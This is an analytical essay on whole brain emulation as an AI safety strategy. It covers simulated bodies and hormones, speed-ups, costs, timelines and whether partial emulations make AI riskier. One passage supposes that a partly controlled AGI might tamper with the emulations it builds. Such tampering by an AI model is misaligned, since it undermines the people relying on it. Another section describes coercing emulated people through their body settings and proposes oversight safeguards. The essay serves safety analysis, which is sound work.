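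The timing of hormones matters as well as the amount. The adrenal glands release the stress hormone cortisol in pulses. Its level starts to rise at two or three in the morning and peaks on waking, according to *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency*. In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks*, Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues (2021) used a drug to suppress cortisol production in 15 healthy men. They gave each man the same 20 milligrams of replacement hormone a day on three schedules, for five days each: a pulse every three hours, a smooth flow that varied over the day, and three daily tablets. The schedule affected how vigorous or tired the men felt in the morning and how their mood varied during the day. The researchers describe this part of the study as exploratory.

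Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues (2023), in *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue*, tested pulses of hydrocortisone in people whose adrenal glands didn't make enough cortisol. The patients received the hormone by pump for six weeks and by tablet for six weeks, without knowing which was delivering it. Among the 21 patients analysed, the pump made no difference to the main outcome, how well they recognised facial expressions, but they reported less fatigue and better mood while using it.

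Patients who take cortisol tablets are in effect living with a crude hormone model. *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* says that standard treatment leaves many of them with low motivation and mental fatigue, though the disease itself may be partly responsible. The trials did not measure honesty or kindness. An emulation's makers could record a volunteer's own cortisol rhythm, since Russell and colleagues used an automatic sampler to take blood every ten minutes for 24 hours.

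Immune signals generally change over hours or days. Wang and Chang note that nobody has described synapses between immune cells and neurons, so the signals seem to reach neurons mainly by diffusing through nearby tissue. An emulated person wouldn't need to get sick, so simulating a steady, healthy level of these signals might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that makers could leave out the pain of inflammation.

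The evidence supports only a rough division between what makers could take from a generic model and what they would need to measure in the person.

| Channel | Generic model | Individual measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Number, spacing and response of fibres | Body shape; numb or unusually sensitive areas |
| Muscles and joints | Skeleton, muscles and stretch sensors | Limb lengths, strength, posture and gait |
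| Nerves from the organs | Typical signals from heart, lungs and gut | Where the fibres lead; how heart and breathing respond to stress |
| Gut | Usual sequence of signals after a meal | How quickly the person gets hungry or full |
| Glucose and oxygen | Almost everything, if the person is healthy | Any tendency to low blood sugar |
| Hormones | Typical daily rhythms and pulses | Usual levels and timing; receptors in the brain |
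| Immune signals | A steady, healthy level | Any long-term inflammation |

If the makers could make only a few individual measurements, they should measure hormones and organ nerves first, because errors there would be the hardest for the emulated person to notice.

### Vertebrate body models so far

Modellers have made the most progress with muscles and bones. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to control a simulated rat in four tasks (*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, 2019). Its successor, the 2024 virtual rodent, learned to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. Both used trained networks, so neither emulated a rat's brain. In November 2026, *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* presented a refined body with 38 controllable joint movements. As its title suggests, it takes the controller's structure from neural circuits.

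simZFish, an embodied simulation of a zebrafish larva from 2025, relies more on known neural circuits. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of combined brain and body models, reports that biological circuitry constrains the artificial network that handles its vision. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* describes its body as four millimetres long, with cameras for eyes and motor-driven hinges between its segments. The virtual fish turns to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do to hold their position in a current. The simulation is a closed loop based partly on a vertebrate's neural circuits, but it reproduces a reflex rather than a motive.

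Human bodies have many more muscles. Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, trained networks to move a virtual body with about 700 muscles. It walked with an average error of at most two degrees per joint, and could also do cartwheels and backflips. Learning one running sequence took seven hours on a single consumer graphics processor. *MSK-Bench* (2026) offers 22 tasks for a 416-muscle body, some involving contact with its surroundings. But according to *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026), researchers have only partly validated complex full-body models.

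Wei and colleagues also found that accurate movement did not guarantee accurate muscle activity. When they trained networks only to imitate a person's walk, the simulated muscle activity had an average correlation of 0.48 with recordings from ten muscle groups. When they also rewarded a match with the recordings, the correlation rose to 0.97, but the walk looked almost identical. Two virtual bodies could therefore walk the same way while the force sensors in their tendons sent the brain different signals.

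Models of the organs come from medicine and use equations rather than trained networks or mapped circuits. *The Creation of Surrogate Models for Fast Estimation of Complex Model Outcomes* describes HumMod, which covers 14 organ systems and represents a healthy 37-year-old man. Another model, BioGears, treats blood flow like current in an electrical circuit. According to *Whole body physiology model to simulate respiratory depression of fentanyl*, it calculates one average value for each organ, vessel or tissue component, with no spatial detail. *A Whole-Body Mathematical Model of Sepsis Progression and Treatment* added a severe infection to BioGears.

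Organ models can also be fast. *Fundamentals of modelling and simulation in physiology* notes that simulators used in medical training already respond realistically in real time. An emulated person would need organ and muscle models joined so that running raised the heart rate and used up glucose. The organ models would also have to produce signals in particular nerve fibres, which requires much finer detail than an average for each organ.

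Fitting such a model to one person is harder still. *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) reserves the term "digital twin" for a model that exchanges data with a patient, so that measurements keep correcting the model and its predictions guide treatment. A brain scan that kills the person ends this exchange, so the makers would have to take every measurement beforehand and could not check the body model against the person afterward.

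Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that current body models often lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and warn that simulations easily produce plausible results and so create false confidence. They advise treating biological quantities, such as joint stiffness, as facts to be measured, rather than adjusting them just to make the simulation look better. For an emulated person, this would mean fitting the virtual heart to recordings of the original person's heart rate rather than to her personality.

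### Life at a thousand times normal speed

The safety proposal gains much of its working time by running emulated people faster than life. At a thousandfold speed-up, a two-second pause by an ordinary person would last

2 × 1,000 = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

for the emulated one. If a friend took an hour to answer a message, the reply would seem to arrive after six weeks.

A robot body would be useless at this speed. For a one-second reach to feel normal, the robot's arm would have to complete it in a millisecond. Covering the same distance in a thousandth of the time takes a million (1,000²) times the acceleration, and so a million times the force from the motors. A dropped cup would also seem to take seven and a half minutes to fall one metre. The emulated person could still operate machines, but only by sending an instruction and returning much later to see the result.

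A simulated body could speed up along with the brain, although today's simulators are too slow. Sandberg and Bostrom say that realistic touch may need a thousand updates per second, which becomes a million at a thousandfold speed-up. The simulator of Wei and colleagues manages about 7,100 steps per second on one graphics processor, in total across all the bodies it runs in parallel, so it would be at least 140 times too slow. But at the same speed-up, a neuron model that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond would need ten million steps per second, so a computer that could run the brain that fast could probably run the body too.

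The simulated day would have to speed up as well. Bodily rhythms such as cortisol's depend partly on light, so the virtual sun would need to rise every 86 seconds of outside time. Eight hours of sleep would take only 29 seconds of outside time but still fill a third of the emulated person's life, so an owner paying for computing time would have a reason to shorten it. Kalafatakis and colleagues kept the daily dose of cortisol the same and still altered how people felt in the morning, so a worker on a compressed schedule might be tired even if every hormone had the correct average level.

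Emulated people would need company that ran at their own speed, which means other emulated people. This would prevent the kind of isolation that volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments could stand for only a few days, but it would not keep the group in touch with everyone else. After one calendar year, its members would be a thousand years removed from ordinary human life. Even if every body model worked perfectly, their values could change together over that time, as any society's do.

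*Alignment as uploading with more steps* says that a copy would have to keep studying the original person to understand her goals and stay loyal to her. At a thousandfold speed-up, the copy would live for nearly three years while the original lived for a day, so it would have very little new to study. The post also acknowledges that running someone 10,000 times faster than everything else until they went insane would break their loyalty, but says competent makers would avoid this.

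The obvious remedy is to slow down regularly and spend time with ordinary people, but this is expensive. Suppose that an emulated person spends one hour of each subjective day at normal speed and the other 23 at a thousandfold. The average speed-up is then

1 ÷ (1/24 + 23/24 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 23.

In Salamon's example, a four-year lead would provide about 94 years of subjective time instead of 4,000. That may still be enough to be useful, and the emulations' values would need to last for a much shorter time. Makers could let only some members of the group slow down, but the rest would then know the outside world mostly through colleagues who had been away for months or years.

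### Control through the body

Whoever runs the body model can change the emulated person's mood and motivation without touching the brain model. They could remove pain, delay hunger or make exhaustion last until the person agreed to something. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that torture could turn an emulated person against the original in nearly every case. At about 1,000 times human speed, the person could suffer almost 17 hours of pain in one minute of outside time, which is too short for most inspectors to notice.

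Some settings give much more control than others. The testosterone trial suggests that a single dose of one hormone would do little to make a man selfish, while months of hunger drove some of Keys's volunteers to break their diet or steal food. Pain, hunger and lack of rest are therefore more worrying than a small change in one hormone. A subtler operator might make the person feel slightly better after each act of obedience. The brain would learn from this as it learns from any reward, so the person could remain changed after the body's settings were restored.

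The same controls could make an emulated person more trustworthy. Makers could keep hormones within the range measured in the original, guarantee sleep, prevent severe pain, and lower a frightened person's heart rate before an important decision. But treating panic is hard to distinguish from removing a justified objection. If the original would have refused an order partly because it made her feel sick, an operator who relieved the emulation's nausea might get her to obey.

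Giving emulated people control of their own bodies would protect them from coercion but create another danger. Someone under pressure to finish a project could switch off tiredness, then hunger, then the discomfort of a guilty conscience. Each change might seem reasonable, and the person would make each later decision while already affected by the earlier changes.

A safer arrangement would divide control of the body model. The emulated person could ask for relief, an independent board could approve any setting outside the original's normal range, and the software could record every change. The person could not check the record alone, because the operator controls everything they see. Outside inspectors would need direct access to the body model, because a brain that matched its original scan could still be receiving signals designed to make the person obey.

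### Three designs

The makers could leave out the body, use a generic one or fit one to the person.

| Design | Premise 1: the copy starts with the original's values | Premise 2: it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| No body | The brain may hold the values, but they are unlikely to guide choices normally | Mental breakdown is likely within subjective days |
| Generic simulated body | Lasting traits probably survive, but moods and urges may differ from the original's | Small mismatches could gradually change what the person learns |
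| Individually fitted body | The closest match, if the measurements are good | Less mismatch at first, but any error lasts, and the body must either age or stop being like the original's |

Leaving out the body would be complicated, because the brain model would still need a value for every chemical in the blood, and zero is rarely neutral. With no cortisol, for instance, the copy would have the brain chemistry of someone with untreated adrenal failure. Makers who supplied a healthy level would already be simulating part of a body.

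Problems in individuals would be easier to detect with a generic body than with a fitted one. If many emulated people shared the same body, testers could learn what was normal in it and notice when someone became unusually anxious or callous, though they could still miss a fault that affected everyone. But a generic body would fit some people worse than others. A woman of 60 who woke up with HumMod's physiology would have the organs of a man of 37, and we can't predict from the hormone studies of patients and volunteers how she would respond to such a complete change.

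A fitted body is the best choice for premise 1, but it would reproduce the original person's ailments. If a thyroid problem had made her slow to anger, the makers would have to decide whether to cure it. They could keep the first copy as close to the original as possible, then change one thing in each additional copy and compare the copies' choices.

The most practical design may combine a standard skeleton and blood gases with individual hormone rhythms and organ responses, so that the makers measure each person where errors seem most likely to affect motives. Under premise 2, though, even a perfect fit would last only for a limited time. Someone working for centuries would need a body that stopped ageing, and no living person could show the makers what such a body should feel like after the first hundred years.

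## Obstacles other than the body

A body model needs a brain model to connect to, and nobody is close to having a model of a human brain. Premise 5 of the safety case is that emulation arrives in time to matter. Whether it does depends on how quickly researchers can map brains and learn how neurons behave, and on what AI can do by then.

### Mapping a human brain

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software found about 16,000 cells in the images, but experts then spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. They had finished 104 cells when the map came out. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take

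86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours,

or about 150 million working years.

Better software is shrinking this obstacle quickly. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, wrote in 2026 for Asimov Press that a tracing program from Google reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If it worked as well on a whole human brain, proofreading would still take people almost two million working years, but many experts expect software to do nearly all of that work too.

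Storage is a smaller obstacle than the size of the raw images suggests. If each image point covers a cube 10 nanometres wide and takes up two bytes, scanning a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres produces about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 trillion gigabytes. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that the wiring itself would need about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. That comes to roughly two petabytes, about a millionth as much.

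The same post estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Faster optics might reduce the cost to about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined them with the most detailed version of the method. A one-year scan would need some 16,000 microscopes.

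Unlike electron microscopy, expansion microscopy can also show which receptors are at a synapse, and so which neurons a hormone could affect. But each round of staining reveals only four to six kinds of molecule, and Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds. The scan destroys the brain, so modellers who later found they had left out an important molecule could not scan that brain again.

### Recording living neurons

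No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts have covered about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe probes that recorded around 100 neurons at a time in people during brain surgery, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

Human brains are too deep for the optical methods that work in small animals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot distinguish single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres in a mouse brain, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. These methods also require genetically altered neurons. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage tissue, and each one detects only the neurons near it. Scanning methods such as fMRI cover the whole brain but average over hundreds of thousands of neurons and respond slowly.

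The amount of data is a further problem. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce

86 billion × 200 ≈ 17 trillion measurements per second.

The widest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons twice a second. A full recording of a human brain at the resolution Zanichelli and colleagues consider would collect almost nine million times as much data, and they conclude that such recordings appear "permanently out of reach".

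One proposal is to record and map small animals thoroughly, learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, and then apply those predictions to a human scan. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But a model needs other properties besides strength, and the method has to capture how one person's neurons differ from another's. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many individuals and so to be generic. A generic emulation would not meet the safety proposal's requirement for a copy of someone trustworthy.

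### How neurons change

Most brain models keep the strength of every synapse fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. An emulation of a person doing months of research would need accurate rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear.

Those rules are hard to discover because the methods that show synapses in enough detail also destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapses again a day later. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine their molecules at set times. The post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Researchers might be able to reuse the results across emulations if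 people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in the rules that change it.

Slightly wrong rules for changing synapses could produce someone who resembled the original but learned differently and had different emotional reactions, much as long-term drug use can alter a person. Such errors threaten premise 2, that the copy keeps its values, even if the body model is perfect. They would also make faults in the body model harder to diagnose. If an emulated person gradually became callous, the cause might be a missing hormone or a bad synapse rule.

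### Speed and cost

Computers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but not faithfully. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, with wiring estimated from coarse brain scans. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time.

Salamon's example assumed a thousandfold speed-up, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit for a detailed emulation on current chips at about fivefold. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times normal speed, the computer has 20 microseconds for each update. The calculations take about 11, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times normal speed, the computer would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations. At a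 thousand times, it would have a tenth of a microsecond, and a single message across the network takes about one microsecond.

With a fivefold speed-up, a four-year lead over competitors would provide 20 years of working time instead of 4,000. The emulated people would have to keep their values for much less time, but testing them would take longer, because observing ten subjective years would take two calendar years.

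Each emulation would need roughly 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. Even at fivefold speed, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times what a senior professional charges. New kinds of hardware or simpler neuron models could greatly change these figures. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation is another option, but it would bring back the problem of a model that behaves like the original for different reasons.

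### Emulation and AI timelines

Schons gives an optimistic date of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The estimate assumes that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly. Schons thinks this is possible in three to eight years.

Most forecasts for AGI are earlier than those for emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. A few forecasts are later. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives AGI a better-than-even chance of taking more than 20 years. But by late 2026 AI was already doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which makes the shorter forecasts more credible. Unless people slow AI down, emulation will very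 probably come too late to be the first advanced AI.

AI could also bring emulation forward by decades. According to the LessWrong post, if AGI arrived tomorrow, correcting the map would cost almost nothing and AI could design better experiments and simulations, leaving only physical delays.

1. Working out how neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
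2. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

Schons thinks the whole process would take at least six months and could easily take more than a year. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up every step, since much of the work involves handling tissue and relies on skills that people acquire over years. Even the longer schedule includes no time for measuring a volunteer's hormones and organs or for finding out whether a copy's values last, and seeing a mouse behave normally for a few weeks would help little with either.

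Salamon mentioned the possibility that, if AGI comes first, a partly controlled AGI could build emulations, which would then design a more sophisticated AGI. People would have to trust the first AGI not to tamper with the emulations, so they would need a partial solution to the problem emulation was meant to solve. They would also have to hold back further AI development while the emulations were built and tested. The LessWrong post gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful and, if so, a 10 percent chance that countries would agree to such a pause, or 1 percent for both. These are rough guesses, but the plan needs both conditions.

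### Partial brain emulations

Trying to speed up emulation might make AI more dangerous. Salamon noted that emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. She was unsure whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes: AI designed from scratch, AI loosely based on the brain, and emulation of a particular person. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eth considered brain-inspired AI the least safe. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a person might have. On this view, safety follows a J-shaped curve, falling at first as AI becomes more like a human brain and then rising steeply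 near a complete copy.

Bostrom had also argued that developing emulation first would mean facing two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours still lists this among the reasons for caution. Eth replied that the second transition would be safer if fast, carefully chosen emulated people managed it. That reply depends on a large speed advantage, so a fivefold limit on that advantage would weaken it.

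To avoid the bottom of the J, Eth favoured research that helps emulation more than it helps brain-inspired AI. Eth's main example was tiny probes that could study synapses inside a living brain, because emulation needs those details while brain-inspired AI mostly needs general principles. But Eth also expected the probes to advance neuroscience broadly, which could help people find those principles too.

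*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* generalizes this worry. It argues that because human intelligence depends on many mechanisms, some much easier to copy than others, researchers will produce partial brain emulations long before they can copy a whole person. These are working models of some of the brain's abilities or mechanisms, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI companies could fill in the missing parts by training and scale up the result. Such a system would probably have the brain's power without its values. The author concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be worse than solving none of it, and that most projects would stop in that range.

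A project could try to keep its results secret, but the author doubts that anything so large would stay secret for long. It could also leave out the slow brain changes that allow learning, which may be the most useful part for AI developers. The author thinks an emulated person who functioned for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

Readers discussed whether teams of short-lived copies could do better by restarting from saved states and passing notes between copies. The author guessed that this becomes plausible when each copy lasts five or ten hours, and that a month would probably be enough. Short lives would also leave little time for a faulty body model to change a copy's lasting traits, though nobody could be sure that the notes preserved what mattered.

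Another reader argued that AI companies are advancing so fast without brain research that partial emulations would make little difference. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* supports this, estimating that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The essay's author answered that the danger is greatest during a pause in AI development, when emulation research could supply the ideas that the pause was meant to hold back. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because emulation is also most likely to be useful during a pause.

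### Byrnes's case for mapping connectomes

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate humans would probably do harm, but makes an exception for mapping connectomes. He makes this argument in a 2023 essay and in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One of them, the cortex, runs a fairly uniform learning method that AI developers would like to copy. Thousands of studies have already examined it, and a connectome records what a brain has learned rather than how it learns, so a complete map would give developers little more that they could use.

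The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the basis of innate drives. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A connectome could show them which groups to study first. If they learned how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to build something similar into an AI. Byrnes thinks this knowledge is almost entirely unnecessary for making AI more capable, so AI companies are unlikely to discover it on their own.

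The essay accepts that mapping alone is safer than a full emulation project but doubts that the benefits can be fully separated from the risks. A whole-brain map would include the cortex, and publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build. The essay also points out that earlier work on AI safety has sped up AI despite good intentions. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each project sceptically, not to reject them all.

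Byrnes has the better argument about connectomes, because the cortex is already well studied. His argument is weaker for models that learn as a brain does, which emulation needs and a map does not provide. A map of innate drives would also help with the problem of the body. Some of the relevant neurons are in the hypothalamus, which monitors hormones and hunger, so the map could help show how bodily signals become motives.

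### Which obstacles more effort could remove

The table starts with the obstacles that money and work seem most likely to remove.

| Obstacle | Would more effort remove it? |
|---|---|
| Tracing neurons and storing the scan | Very probably, through better software and more computers |
| Scanning a human brain | Probably, for billions of dollars, if researchers know which molecules to look for |
| Modelling the body | Largely for movement and the senses; less certainly for hormones and organs |
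| Learning how synapses change | Perhaps, but nobody knows how many measurements this requires |
| Recording every neuron in a living human | Probably not, so modellers must infer what they cannot record |
| Arriving before AGI | Very unlikely unless AI development slows down |
| Helping to create less safe AI | No, more effort could make this worse |

The body ranks above the rules for synapses because it is much easier to measure. Doctors can track living volunteers' hormones and heart rate, but they cannot watch their synapses change. Solving the body problem would hardly change the date of the first human emulation, because there would still be no brain model to put in the body. If the body is part of the mind, no amount of work on substitute signals would remove the body as an obstacle.
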